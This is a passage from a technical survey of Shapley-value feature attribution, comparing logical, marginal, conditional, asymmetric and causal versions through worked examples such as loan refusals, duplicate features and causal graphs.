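With L = 1, a change in the feature of up to 5 per cent and a threshold of 1 per cent in the output, five runs detect the effect 92 per cent of the time. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that can change together. Bilodeau and colleagues put it at about 20,000 for ten features. Their SHAP settings, with 500 coalitions and 100 references, imply more runs, about 50,000 for each input, but SHAP scores every feature at once.

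Measuring how a model responds to a changed input requires access to the model. Developers and auditors usually have that access, so they have little reason to infer the response from a Shapley value. A rejected loan applicant usually can't query the model and may have to rely on whatever the lender sends.

### Inputs that cannot change the answer

Joao Marques-Silva and his collaborators reach a similar conclusion from logic and state it more harshly. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example with two features that are each 0 or 1. The output is 1 whenever x₁ = 1. When x₁ = 0, it is 3/2 if x₂ = 1 and −1/2 if x₂ = 0. At (1, 1), changing x₂ does nothing and changing x₁ raises the output to 3/2. If all four inputs are equally likely, x₁ contributes 1/4 when it is added first and −1/4 when it is added second, so its Shapley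 value is 0. The Shapley value of x₂ is 1/4. Someone who chose which input to change by the larger Shapley value would therefore choose x₂, which has no effect at this point.

The general argument depends on a definition of relevance that Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, take from the logic of abduction, the study of how to infer explanations from observations. As in ICECREAM, a set of feature values is sufficient if it guarantees the prediction. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any value breaks the guarantee. A feature is relevant if its value belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set. The relevant features are also exactly those that appear in at least one minimal set of changes that would alter the prediction, so an irrelevant feature is never needed to guarantee the prediction or to change it.

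*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) includes a Boolean function of four features that outputs 1 if x₄ = 1 and exactly one of x₁, x₂ and x₃ is 0, and outputs 0 otherwise. At (1, 1, 1, 1) the output is 0. Fixing x₁, x₂ and x₃ at 1 guarantees that output, and no other minimal set of features does, so those three features are relevant and x₄ is irrelevant. Changing any one of the three to 0 changes the output to 1, whereas changing only x₄ leaves it at 0.

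If all 16 inputs are equally likely, the expected output depends only on how many of the first three features are known and on whether x₄ is:

| Known among x₁, x₂, x₃ | x₄ unknown | x₄ known | Contribution of x₄ |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3/16 | 3/8 | 3/16 |
| one | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| two | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| all three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each row has a weight of 1/4, so the Shapley value of x₄ is 11/64, or about 0.17. The four values must add up to 0 − 3/16, which leaves about −0.12 for each of the other three. The irrelevant feature, x₄, therefore has the largest Shapley value in absolute terms.

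This ranking depends on the assumed distribution of the inputs. If x₄ were 1 in 80 per cent of cases instead of half, its value would be 0.07 and the others would stay at about −0.12, so x₄ would come last. The order switches at about 65 per cent. However, x₄'s value would be zero only if x₄ were always 1. Huang and Marques-Silva assume that all inputs are equally likely, which is enough to prove that such cases exist but is rarely true of real data.

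How common these cases are depends on whether one counts functions or individual predictions. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, checked all 65,534 non-constant Boolean functions of four features. In 62 per cent of them, some irrelevant feature outscored a relevant one, and in 1.9 per cent an irrelevant feature had the highest score. A function counts towards these percentages if the problem occurs at even one of its 16 inputs. According to their table, the first problem affects 10 per cent of individual predictions and the second affects 0.16 per cent. *A Refutation* proves that both problems can occur with any number of features from four upwards, and *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) adds further constructions in which an irrelevant feature scores highest. These proofs don't establish how often the problems occur in trained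 models.

### Guarantees and averages

One reply is that relevance differs from average influence. Learning that x₄ = 1 doubles the expected output from 3/16 to 3/8, because the output can be 1 only if x₄ = 1. The positive Shapley value of x₄ correctly describes this effect on the expected output, even though the actual output was 0. Huang and Marques-Silva reject this defence of the positive sign, arguing that changing the prediction never requires changing x₄ either. That is true at this input, but a Shapley value also averages over coalitions in which the other features are unknown.

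They also quote Štrumbelj and Kononenko's claim that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of zero. In context, the claim restates the dummy axiom. That axiom doesn't apply to x₄, because x₄ changes the value of seven of the eight coalitions it can join.

A weakness of relevance is that it ignores probability. Suppose a model's output is 1 if x₁ = 1 or if twenty other features are all 1, and every feature is 0. Knowing that x₁ = 0 makes an output of 0 almost certain. If each of the other twenty were equally likely to be 0 or 1, they would all be 1 in fewer than one case in a million. Yet each of the twenty is relevant, because guaranteeing the output requires fixing x₁ and one of the twenty, and any of them will do. Someone who wants to know what drives the model's predictions in general therefore has good reason to prefer an average. The logical critique is strongest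 against using Shapley values to decide which input to change, and for that use the four-feature example is as damaging as claimed.

In later work, the group keeps Shapley's formula and replaces the game. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) proposes new value functions, and *The Explanation Game -- Rekindled* (2025) attributes the flaws solely to the old game. This is a considerable retreat from "refuting" Shapley values, and it agrees with what other critics had been saying about the choice of game. The new value functions are based on sufficiency. In the simplest version, a coalition is worth 1 if its features' values guarantee the prediction and 0 if they don't. For the four-feature function, x₁, x₂ and x₃ then get 1/3 each and x₄ gets 0. In the two-feature example, x₁ gets all the credit. The rejected applicant's gender and department, which are sufficient only together, get 1/2 each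 instead of 0.

These are better answers for someone who wants to know what the decision rested on, but they have drawbacks. The numbers add up to 1 instead of to the prediction's distance from the average, and they are never negative, so they don't show whether a feature raised or lowered the prediction. When the output is a number, someone has to decide how small a change counts as no change, and Létoffé and colleagues include a tolerance for this. If only the full set of features guarantees a prediction, as can happen with complicated models, every feature gets the same share. Proving a guarantee also requires reasoning about every possible input. Létoffé and colleagues describe explanations based on a sample of the model's behaviour as an alternative, but such a guarantee holds only for that sample.

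### What people take the numbers to mean

Studies collected by Kumar and colleagues suggest that many users don't understand Shapley values as differences from an average. If they did, the problems above would do little harm. Kaur and colleagues (2020) observed and surveyed data scientists using interpretability tools, including SHAP. Many misunderstood what a SHAP analysis represents but still relied on it to judge whether a model was ready for deployment. Data scientists have technical training, so there is little reason to expect loan applicants or patients to do better. Weerts and colleagues (2019) found no evidence that SHAP explanations helped people assess whether a prediction was correct.

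Familiar results can also make people less critical. Passi and Jackson (2018) observed a corporate data science team and saw managers accept a model as useful because its top-ranked features matched their intuitions. When other features looked odd, a data scientist explained that models use complex mathematics and can reveal things people don't yet understand. If people reason in both of these ways, they won't treat any result as evidence against the model.

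Simpler models don't fully solve the problem. In experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2018), people who saw a transparent model with few features were better at predicting its outputs but worse at noticing when it had made a large mistake, apparently because they had too much information. The study didn't test Shapley values, so it is more relevant to the proposal to use simpler models than to SHAP.

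### Asking for a different decision

Part of the trouble may be that people want to know something different from what Shapley values measure. Kumar and colleagues cite a review of the social sciences by Miller (2019), which found that people explain events by contrast, asking "Why P rather than Q?", where Q is something that didn't happen. Shapley values also involve a contrast, but the Q is the average prediction, and there may be no case with that output. For example, the office-occupancy tree has an average output of 0.24, but someone asking why it classed a room as empty wants a comparison with a room it classed as occupied.

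Using an approved applicant as the reference, as Merrick and Taly suggest, gives a better contrast, but the Shapley values still don't show what to change. Suppose a lender approves people who earn at least $50,000 and owe at most $10,000. The applicant fails both conditions and the reference meets both. Counting approval as 1 and rejection as 0, the applicant's income and debt each have a Shapley value of −1/2. Raising income alone would still leave the applicant rejected, as would paying off debt alone, so the −1/2 for income doesn't mean that a higher income would get them halfway to approval. Kumar and colleagues point out that the effect of changing one input to the reference's value, with the others left as they are, is only one of the contributions that the Shapley value averages. It is the contribution the feature makes when it joins last, which is 0 for both features here.

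A counterfactual explanation answers the applicant's question directly by describing an input that would have received the desired output, such as "you would have been approved with an income of $50,000 and debts of $10,000". Wachter and colleagues formalised this approach in 2017, and Ustun and colleagues (2019) restricted the search to features that a person can change, since an applicant cannot act on advice to be younger. For the one-feature quadratic, a search for a higher score would correctly find nothing, because 2 is the maximum.

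Such an explanation is true of the input it describes, and the lender can verify it with a single run of the model. But it doesn't show how much each feature mattered, and there are usually many possible counterfactuals, so someone has to choose which to give. It may also reveal little about how the model treats other inputs. Günther and colleagues prove that counterfactual explanations, like gradients, are uninformative about differentiable functions in general unless there is a limit on how fast the output can change. Without such a limit, an applicant who earns $52,000 instead of $50,000 might still be rejected. The researchers doubt that explanations of single points, whether counterfactuals or Shapley values, could satisfy the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act. In this example, the lender could solve the problem by giving a range instead of a point: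 any income of $50,000 or more, with debts of $10,000 or less.

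## What should stand in for the features left out of a coalition?

Income and debt tend to rise together, so a lender's records may contain few people who earn a lot and owe nothing. Shapley values depend on how one handles such combinations. The marginal rule fills in left-out features without regard to the known ones, while the conditional rule takes the known ones into account. When features correlate, the two rules usually give different Shapley values, and researchers disagree about which to use.

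### Credit for a feature the model ignores

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) shows the difference with the model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. Each feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and x₂ always equals x₁.

| Known features | Marginal rule | Conditional rule |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x₁ | x₁ | x₁ |
| x₂ | 1/2 | x₁ |
| x₁, x₂ | x₁ | x₁ |

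Under the conditional rule, knowing x₂ reveals x₁ and therefore the output. So x₂ adds x₁ − 1/2 when it joins first and nothing when it joins second. Its Shapley value is the average of these, x₁/2 − 1/4, which is 1/4 when both features are 1 and −1/4 when both are 0. x₁ gets the same value. Under the marginal rule, x₂ gets 0 and x₁ gets the whole difference from the average, x₁ − 1/2.

The conditional result is consistent with the dummy axiom, which gives nothing to a player who adds nothing in the game, because x₂ does add something to the empty coalition in the conditional game. Janzing and colleagues make this point, but argue that people who want to explain a model care about the corresponding guarantee for the model: a feature that f ignores should get zero, which only the marginal rule ensures.

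### A program's inputs as causes of its output

The main argument for the marginal rule is causal. A program computes its output from its inputs, so the inputs cause the output, whatever causes what in the world outside. Janzing and colleagues separate a person's actual characteristics from the numbers entered into the program. Ordinarily the entries copy the characteristics. To find out what the entries in a coalition S do, we set them to x_S from outside, which cuts their link to anyone's characteristics. The other entries still copy those of a randomly chosen person, since typing a number into one box doesn't change what belongs in the next. They therefore keep their overall distribution, and for the program's output Y we have

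$$E[Y\mid do(X_S=x_S)]=E\bigl[f(x_S,\,X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

The right-hand side is the marginal value function. In the example, if we observe that x₂ is 1, we know that x₁ is 1 too. But entering 1 for x₂ leaves the entry for x₁ equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the output depends only on the entry for x₁.

The intervention cuts only the links between the known features and the left-out ones. The left-out features stay correlated with one another because their values are drawn together from the same row of data. According to Kumar and colleagues, Quantitative Input Influence, a method that Datta and colleagues published in 2016, draws each left-out feature separately, which removes those correlations too.

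The argument concerns only the program, so it needs no causal graph of the features, but it also supports no conclusions about the world, as the barometer example showed. It makes a strong case for the marginal rule when the question is what the program does with its entries, but it doesn't show that everyone who wants an explanation is asking that question.

### What the SHAP software computes

SHAP's theory uses the conditional rule, and Kernel SHAP used the marginal rule only to approximate it. Janzing and colleagues were therefore defending Kernel SHAP's calculations against SHAP's theory. If the marginal version is the right quantity, a better approximation to the conditional one makes the explanation worse. They wanted to discourage such improvements and named two: a method by Aas and colleagues (2019) and TreeSHAP, which Lundberg and colleagues introduced in 2018 for models made of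 decision trees.

TreeSHAP estimated conditional expectations from the proportion of matching training rows that end up in each leaf of a tree. This is fast, but the tree contains no information about features it doesn't use. A tree for the model f = x₁ splits only on x₁, so the estimate gives both leaves equal weight whatever the value of x₂. It stays at 1/2, and x₂ gets zero, although its Shapley value under the true conditional expectations is 1/4 or −1/4. Kumar and colleagues note that TreeSHAP isn't set up to credit features that the model ignores, even though it is meant to follow the conditional rule.

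Janzing and colleagues report that the package's tree explainer had changed in line with their argument by November 2019. A year later, Kumar and colleagues listed two versions of TreeSHAP, a conditional one and an "interventional" one that computes marginal values. The interventional setting was still in the package in 2026, when Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads tested it in *The Attribution Impossibility* and described it as an approximation based on background data. Readers of a chart labelled "SHAP values" therefore can't tell which game was used unless the chart's maker also names the explainer and the setting.

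### Why one might want to credit an unused feature

Someone looking for discrimination may want an explanation to credit features the model doesn't use, which Janzing and colleagues object to. Lenders who practised redlining refused applicants from certain neighbourhoods and thereby refused members of certain races. If a model uses postcode but not race, the marginal value of race is zero for every applicant. If an auditor adds race to the list of players and uses the conditional rule, race gets credit to the extent that it helps predict postcode and so the output. Kumar and colleagues link this to work by Adler and colleagues (2018), who measure the information in a feature by trying to predict it from the others. Merrick and Taly, by contrast, regard credit for an unused feature as a paradox.

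Michiels and colleagues use two imaginary settings to argue that both sides are right. In both, the model is f = x₁ and the features depend on each other. In a courtroom, x₁ records whether a convict has reoffended before, x₂ is race and the output is the risk of reoffending. The convict is entitled to learn that the model doesn't use race, so race should get zero credit. In a hospital, x₁ is a high heart rate, x₂ is obesity and the output is the risk of a heart attack. They argue that obesity should get some credit here, because losing weight could lower the heart rate and therefore the predicted risk.

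In the hospital case, a conditional value cannot show whether losing weight would help. The value would be the same if a high heart rate led to obesity, or if a third condition caused both, and losing weight would not help in either case. Michiels and colleagues acknowledge that causal relations are more intuitive than associations, but they use associations because causal knowledge is often missing.

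Conditional values are also rather imprecise for finding proxies. In the example with f = x₁, both features get the same value, so an auditor can't tell which one the model uses. The marginal value shows which, and a direct check of how well postcode predicts race would reveal the proxy without any Shapley values. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes another use of Shapley values, in which an auditor trains a second classifier to guess the protected attribute from the Shapley values of the model's decisions. If the guesses are better than chance, the explanations differ between groups. This can happen even when the groups receive equal outcomes, because a bias in one feature can offset a bias in another. The standard is strict, since a model that uses only income would fail it wherever the groups' incomes differ.

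The other reason to condition is to keep the data realistic. If a coalition contains only a height of two metres, the marginal rule will sometimes combine it with a weight of 45 kilograms. Kumar and colleagues credit Aas and colleagues, and Frye and colleagues (also 2019), with methods that try to draw the left-out features from plausible cases. The explanation then depends on outputs for the kinds of people the model may have to score.

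### Inputs that cannot exist

Some combinations of feature values are impossible, not just rare. In an example from Kumar and colleagues, x₁ and x₂ are independent standard normal features, and a third feature is their product, x₃ = x₁x₂. To compute the marginal value of the coalition {x₁, x₂}, we hold x₁ and x₂ fixed and fill in x₃ with values from other rows, which generally don't equal x₁x₂. The training data contains no such inputs, so training doesn't determine what the model should output for them.

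Three models that agree on every real input show how much this matters. For an input of (1, 1, 1), all of them predict 1:

| Model | Marginal value of x₁ | Marginal value of x₂ | Marginal value of x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₃ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| x₁x₂ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 101x₃ − 100x₁x₂ | −50 | −50 | 101 |

No amount of real data could distinguish these models, because x₃ − x₁x₂ is always zero. The conditional rule gives them all the same values of 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3.

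The marginal values accurately describe three different formulas, and a developer who wants to know what a program computes may find it useful to learn that it contains a term like −100x₁x₂. For someone interested in the model's decisions about real people, the −50 is an artefact. Hooker and Mentch (2019), cited by Kumar and colleagues, showed that such methods can be very sensitive to how a model extrapolates. People have also exploited this sensitivity to make biased models look fair.

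### Duplicates and a million distributions

The conditional rule is hard to apply in practice because it requires the distribution of the left-out features given the known ones for every coalition. With 20 features, that means about a million distributions. Nobody has enough data to estimate them all separately, so the analyst also has to model how the features relate to each other. Any mistakes in that second model end up in the explanation of the model being explained.

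Even with perfect knowledge of the distributions, the values depend on which features the analyst counts as players. Kumar and colleagues derive general formulas for what happens when an analyst adds a duplicate feature. For example, let f = x_A·x_B at (1, 1), with independent features of mean zero. A coalition is worth 1 if it contains both features and 0 otherwise, so each gets 1/2. Now add a feature C that always equals B. Knowing C reveals B, so a coalition is worth 1 if it contains A and at least one of B and C, and 0 otherwise. This is the same game as Shapley's glove market, with A as the scarce right glove, so A gets 2/3, and B and C get 1/6 each.

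The predictions haven't changed, but A's share has risen from 1/2 to 2/3, and the combined share of B and its copy has fallen from 1/2 to 1/3. If B is a sensitive feature and C a harmless-looking one that matches it perfectly, two fairness audits of what is effectively the same model will produce different numbers. Each further copy would reduce the combined share again, so someone could make a feature look less important by listing it several times.

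The marginal rule does better here, though duplicates can still affect its values. If the model ignores C, then C gets zero and the other values don't change. If the model uses the average of the copies, x_A(x_B + x_C)/2, A still gets 1/2 and each copy gets 1/4. But the split between the copies depends entirely on how the model uses them, and training on identical columns doesn't determine that.

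### Two questions, or one value in two parts

Chen and colleagues proposed choosing between being "true to the model" and "true to the data". As Michiels and colleagues summarise it, marginal values suit a loan applicant who wants to know which features directly raise the chance of approval. Conditional values suit a scientist studying gene expression in patients with a blood cancer, where these values identified more of the true underlying variables.

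The distinction is useful, although the loan example overstates what marginal values can show. They identify the features that the model uses, but as the quadratic model showed, they don't indicate whether raising one of them would raise the score. Michiels and colleagues object to the slogan because a conditional value still depends on the model's outputs, which in their view makes it true to both the model and the data. It can also reflect the model's mistakes about the data, since a model that is too simple will miss real relationships.

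They prefer to report both kinds of influence by splitting each conditional contribution. Suppose feature i joins a coalition S, and R is the set of features that remain unknown. The contribution is the sum of a model part and a dependence part:

$$\text{model part}=E[f(x_S,x_i,X_R)\mid x_S]-E[f(x_S,X_i,X_R)\mid x_S]$$

$$\text{dependence part}=E[f(x_S,x_i,X_R)\mid x_S,x_i]-E[f(x_S,x_i,X_R)\mid x_S]$$

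The model part measures the effect of entering xᵢ while the guesses about the remaining features stay as they were. The dependence part measures the effect of revising those guesses in the light of xᵢ. Averaging each part over the orders of joining splits the Shapley value in the same way. The table does this at (1, 1) for the model f = x₁ with identical features and for x₁ + 3x₂, the linear model from the discussion of residuals, with a correlation of 0.9:

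| Model | Feature | Model part | Dependence part | Conditional value | Marginal value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | x₁ | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| x₁ | x₂ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| x₁ + 3x₂ | x₁ | 0.55 | 1.35 | 1.9 | 1 |
| x₁ + 3x₂ | x₂ | 1.65 | 0.45 | 2.1 | 3 |

The split recovers information that the conditional values alone don't give. In the model f = x₁, all the credit for x₂ comes from dependence, so the convict can see that the model doesn't use race. In the linear model, the conditional values are nearly equal, but their model parts have the same 1 to 3 ratio as the weights.

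However, the model part is not the marginal value, because it still conditions on the features already in the coalition. For the linear model, the model parts add up to 2.2, although the prediction is 4 above average. Michiels and colleagues concede that neither part satisfies efficiency by itself. The reader also gets twice as many numbers, and the analyst still has to estimate all the conditional distributions.

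### One approved applicant as the reference

Lenders can avoid estimating distributions by replacing left-out features with the values of one chosen applicant. Nair, Feng and colleagues in Wells Fargo's model-risk group recommend this in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) for explaining why an application was refused, which American law requires lenders to do. Their method applies Merrick and Taly's single-reference game to predicted risk, using an applicant the model would approve as the reference. It only requires running the model, four times if there are two features.

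Nair and colleagues say that their method works with any reference point, but the reasons it gives depend on which one is chosen. Suppose a risk score falls by one point for every $10,000 of income and every two years of credit history. The refused applicant earns $40,000 and has two years of history. Compared with someone who earns $60,000 and has twelve years, income accounts for 2 points and history for 5. Compared with someone who earns $200,000 and has thirty years, income accounts for 16 points and history for 14, so the main reason for the refusal changes from history to income. Nair and colleagues describe reference points near the top of the range as common practice and suggest that medians may be more reasonable. Another option is the nearest point that the model would approve, as in a counterfactual explanation, but that point would differ between applicants, which could be hard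 to explain to customers.

A fixed reference can also produce impossible inputs. If x₃ is the product of x₁ and x₂, a refused applicant might be at (1, 1, 1) and the reference, an approved applicant, at (3, 2, 6). The coalition {x₁, x₂} keeps the refused applicant's x₁ and x₂ but takes x₃ from the reference, which gives the impossible input (1, 1, 6).

### Reporting the choice

Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions and that researchers should therefore state theirs. Their survey ends with a ten-item reporting checklist based on five choices that distinguish attribution methods. For Shapley values, the most important choices are usually the value function and the reference data. The other three (a path between inputs, a distribution of small perturbations and a rule for passing credit through a network) mostly concern other methods. As evidence that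 such choices matter, they cite Krishna and colleagues' comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

Marginal and conditional Shapley values can be equal even when features are dependent, contrary to the survey's claim that they always differ unless the features are independent. For the model x₁ + x₂ at (1, 1), with normal features of mean 0 and variance 1, both rules give each feature a value of 1 at every correlation. Under the conditional rule with correlation a, each feature adds 1 + a when it joins first and 1 − a when it joins second, and these average to 1.

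A checklist would at least stop people from unknowingly comparing values from different games. But readers can't learn from it what a given choice implies, and many who read "we used the marginal value function with 100 background rows" won't know that the values may depend on impossible inputs.

### What a value of zero means

The choice of game is most likely to mislead when a feature's value is zero, because people tend to read zero as "irrelevant". The preprint *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) distinguishes several things this could mean. The model might ignore the feature. The feature might be unrelated to the outcome. It might add no information once the other features are known, or removing it might not make the best achievable predictions worse. Or changing it in the world might have no effect.

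The model f = x₁ with identical features x₁ and x₂ shows how some of these meanings differ. The model doesn't use x₂, and x₂ adds no information once x₁ is known, but x₂ alone predicts the output perfectly. The conditional Shapley value of x₂ is nonzero because it also counts what x₂ adds to the empty coalition. So despite its name, the conditional Shapley value doesn't test whether a feature is informative given all the others.

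Raskutti and colleagues prove that some of these meanings coincide under certain assumptions:

- A feature that the model ignores is also one that adds no information beyond the other features, and vice versa, if the outcome is exactly f(X) with no noise, f is sufficiently regular and the feature can still vary when the others are fixed. Duplicates violate the last condition.
- "Adds no information" is equivalent to "can be removed without loss" if the class of models is rich enough to contain the true relationship and the measure of loss rewards getting the whole distribution of the outcome right.
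- "Unrelated to the outcome" is equivalent to "has no causal effect" if an experimenter assigned the feature's values at random.

These are sufficient conditions, and the data that people usually explain with SHAP are noisy, correlated and not from an experiment. We generally can't move from one meaning to another.

A Shapley value of zero also does not prove that a feature is irrelevant in the sense its game measures, because the feature's contributions can cancel, as they did in the admissions rule. When features are correlated, contributions can cancel under the conditional rule even in a linear model. For 3x₂ − x₁ at (1, 1), with a correlation of 0.5, x₁ adds 0.5 when it joins first and −0.5 when it joins second. Its conditional value is therefore zero, although the model uses x₁ and x₁ is correlated with the output.

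The preprint states that a feature is guaranteed a Shapley value of zero if intervening on it never changes the expected output. But the formula covers only interventions on that feature alone, which isn't enough to guarantee a zero value. If the model's output is the product of two independent features with mean zero, intervening on either one alone leaves the expected output at zero, yet at (1, 1) each feature's Shapley value is 1/2. The guarantee holds under the stronger condition in the accompanying text, that adding the feature leaves the value of every coalition unchanged.

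Raskutti and colleagues also discuss MinShap, a recent method that replaces the average contribution with the smallest one. If a feature adds nothing once the others are known, its smallest contribution is zero, however much it adds to smaller coalitions. In simulated chains where one feature affects the next and only the last affects the outcome, MinShap correctly gave the earlier features zero. SAGE, a Shapley method that divides up predictive accuracy, credited them and did worse than every other method in the comparison. But MinShap assumes that a feature which adds nothing to one coalition adds nothing to any larger one. Products of features break this assumption, and MinShap gave every feature zero in the simulations with pairwise products. Most of these simulations used the true function instead of a trained model, so the results show what the methods measure under favourable conditions.

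### Rankings that change when the model is retrained

When two features are nearly interchangeable, how much a model relies on each may depend on the random seed used in training. In an example from Caraker and colleagues, a credit model uses income and the ratio of debt to income. When the model is retrained on the same data with different seeds, income may rank first in importance about half the time and the debt ratio the other half.

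Their preprint proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A ranking is faithful if it agrees with the importance scores of the model it describes, stable if it is the same for every retrained model, and complete if it has no ties. Suppose one model gives income a higher score than the debt ratio, and a retrained model does the reverse. A complete ranking has to put one feature above the other, and a stable ranking has to keep that order for both models, so it contradicts one model's scores.

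The proof assumes that retraining can produce two such models, which the preprint calls the Rashomon property. The stronger claim, that either order is equally likely, also requires the data and the training procedure to treat the features symmetrically and exact ties to have probability zero. The preprint gives only an informal argument for the condition on ties. Caraker and colleagues checked 305 theorems and lemmas by computer, which verifies that the conclusions follow from the assumptions but not that the assumptions hold for any particular dataset. Their survey of 77 public datasets is more informative about practice, and they found unstable rankings in 68 per cent of them. These rankings use scores averaged over many predictions, so the theorem doesn't cover explanations of a single decision.

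They argue that conditional values do not avoid the problem if the two features have equal causal effects and symmetric positions in the causal graph. The ranking does still flip between models, but conditional values can show that the features are practically tied. Suppose two equally accurate models are 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ and 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂, and the features have a correlation of 0.95. At (1, 1), the marginal values are 0.5 and 1.5 for the first model and the reverse for the second. The conditional values are 0.975 and 1.025 for the first model and again the reverse for the second.

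The preprint's experiments don't settle the matter. They used the SHAP package's interventional setting, which computes marginal values, and Caraker and colleagues warn that this isn't a definitive test of conditional attribution. Their results for features with unequal effects are also inconsistent. At a correlation of 0.9 and a difference in effects of 0.2, the order flips 48 per cent of the time in one table and never in another.

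Their remedy is to train perhaps 25 models, average the importance scores and report features with similar averages as tied. For the least stable pair in a breast cancer dataset, the order still flipped 29.8 per cent of the time with 25 models, and the flipping stopped only with 50. The averages describe what training on these data tends to produce, which is what a scientist studying the data would want. But an applicant's refusal comes from only one model. If that model relied on income alone, a notice citing income and the debt ratio jointly, as Caraker and colleagues recommend, would be stable across retraining but would misdescribe the refusal.

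## Can a causal graph of the features correct the explanation of a prediction?

A model that predicts bicycle hire may use both the season and the temperature. The season affects the temperature but not the reverse, and neither standard value function takes this into account. Even the conditional one uses only correlation, which is the same whichever feature causes the other. Two proposals add this causal knowledge, one by restricting the order in which features can be added and the other by changing the value function. Both still explain the model's output f(x), not the number of bicycles people actually hire.

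### Causes before effects

Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, drop the symmetry axiom. Instead of counting all n! orders equally, they give each order π a weight w(π), and the weights add up to 1:

$$\phi_i^{(w)}=\sum_{\pi}w(\pi)\,\bigl[v(B\cup\{i\})-v(B)\bigr]$$

Here B is the set of features that join before i in the order π, and v is the conditional value function. Asymmetric Shapley values include causal knowledge by giving equal weight to every order in which known causes join before their effects, and no weight to the others. A cause then gets credit for everything it reveals about its effects, while an effect gets credit only for what it adds once its causes are known.

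In the earlier example f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, with x₂ always equal to x₁, the conditional Shapley value splits the credit equally. If x₁ causes x₂, the asymmetric version gives all the credit to x₁. If x₂ causes x₁, all the credit goes to x₂, even though the model does not use x₂.

The other three axioms hold for any choice of weights. Frye and colleagues also describe the opposite choice, which puts effects before causes and favours immediate causes over root causes. With no knowledge of the causal order, all orders get equal weight and the result is the ordinary conditional Shapley value.

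Their main example is a neural network that uses census data to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. They required age, sex, native country and race to join before the eight other features, which include education, marital status and occupation. They averaged the resulting values over the dataset to divide the model's accuracy among the features. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, about 3 per cent of accuracy. That is a large share, because the model is right 85 per cent of the time and always guessing the larger class would be right 76 per cent of the time. Sex evidently predicts income through features such as marital status, occupation and working hours.

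The order is hard to dispute, since occupation doesn't determine age. But the order alone doesn't make the values causal, because the conditional rule also credits a feature for correlations caused by a confounder. This is probably a minor problem for sex, which is close to random at birth. It could be larger for native country, since family circumstances may affect both where people are born and what education they get.

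### Interventions on the features

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, keep all the orders and use a different value function:

$$v(S)=E\bigl[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S)\bigr]$$

The left-out features now have the distribution that would result if someone set the known features in the world. Fixing the season changes the likely temperatures, but fixing the temperature leaves the season as it was. The Shapley values of this game are the causal Shapley values, and they satisfy all four axioms. (Janzing and colleagues start from the same formula but apply it to the entries in a program, which don't affect one another, and so arrive at the marginal rule.)

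Heskes and colleagues split each contribution into two effects. Suppose feature i joins coalition S, and R contains the features that remain unknown:

$$\text{direct}=E[f(x_S,x_i,X_R)\mid do(x_S)]-E[f(x_S,X_i,X_R)\mid do(x_S)]$$

$$\text{indirect}=E[f(x_S,x_i,X_R)\mid do(x_S,x_i)]-E[f(x_S,x_i,X_R)\mid do(x_S)]$$

The direct effect comes from giving the model xᵢ while the remaining features keep their distribution. The indirect effect comes from how setting xᵢ changes that distribution. Replacing the interventions with observations gives the model part and the dependence part that Michiels and colleagues later used for conditional values. Marginal values contain only direct effects.

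### Four graphs with the same data

To compare the methods, Heskes and colleagues use a linear model that ignores its first feature. Let f = 2x₂, let both features have mean zero, and let the expected value of x₂ be 0.5x₁ when x₁ is known. At (1, 1), the prediction is 2 and the average is 0. Four different causal graphs can produce this same distribution:

- Chain: x₁ affects x₂, as season affects temperature.
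- Fork: x₂ affects x₁. Here x₂ could be the season and x₁ the temperature, in a model of hotel occupancy that uses only the season.
- Confounder: a third variable affects both features. A genetic predisposition might cause both obesity and sleep apnoea, in a model that predicts hours of sleep.
- Cycle: each feature affects the other, as obesity and sleep apnoea may do.

Once x₂ is known, the output is 2, so only v({x₁}) depends on the rule. This value is 0 under the marginal rule and 2·0.5 = 1 under the conditional rule. Under the causal rule, it is 1 for the chain and the cycle, where setting x₁ changes x₂, and 0 for the fork and the confounder.

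If v({x₁}) is 0, x₂ adds 2 in either order, so the Shapley values are (0, 2). If v({x₁}) is 1, x₁ adds 1 when it joins first and 0 when it joins second, while x₂ adds 2 when first and 1 when second. Averaging over both orders gives (0.5, 1.5), and counting only the order with x₁ first gives (1, 1).

| Method | Chain | Fork | Confounder | Cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | (0, 2) | (0, 2) | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
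| Conditional | (0.5, 1.5) | (0.5, 1.5) | (0.5, 1.5) | (0.5, 1.5) |
| Asymmetric conditional | (1, 1) | (0, 2) | (0.5, 1.5) | (0.5, 1.5) |
| Causal | (0.5, 1.5) | (0, 2) | (0, 2) | (0.5, 1.5) |
| Asymmetric causal | (1, 1) | (0, 2) | (0, 2) | (0.5, 1.5) |

Marginal and symmetric conditional values depend only on the model and the distribution of the data, which all four graphs share, so they can't distinguish the graphs, even with more data. Asymmetric conditional values distinguish some of the graphs, but in the confounder case they give x₁ credit of 0.5 even though changing x₁ would not affect x₂ or the output. Causal values give x₁ no credit in that case.

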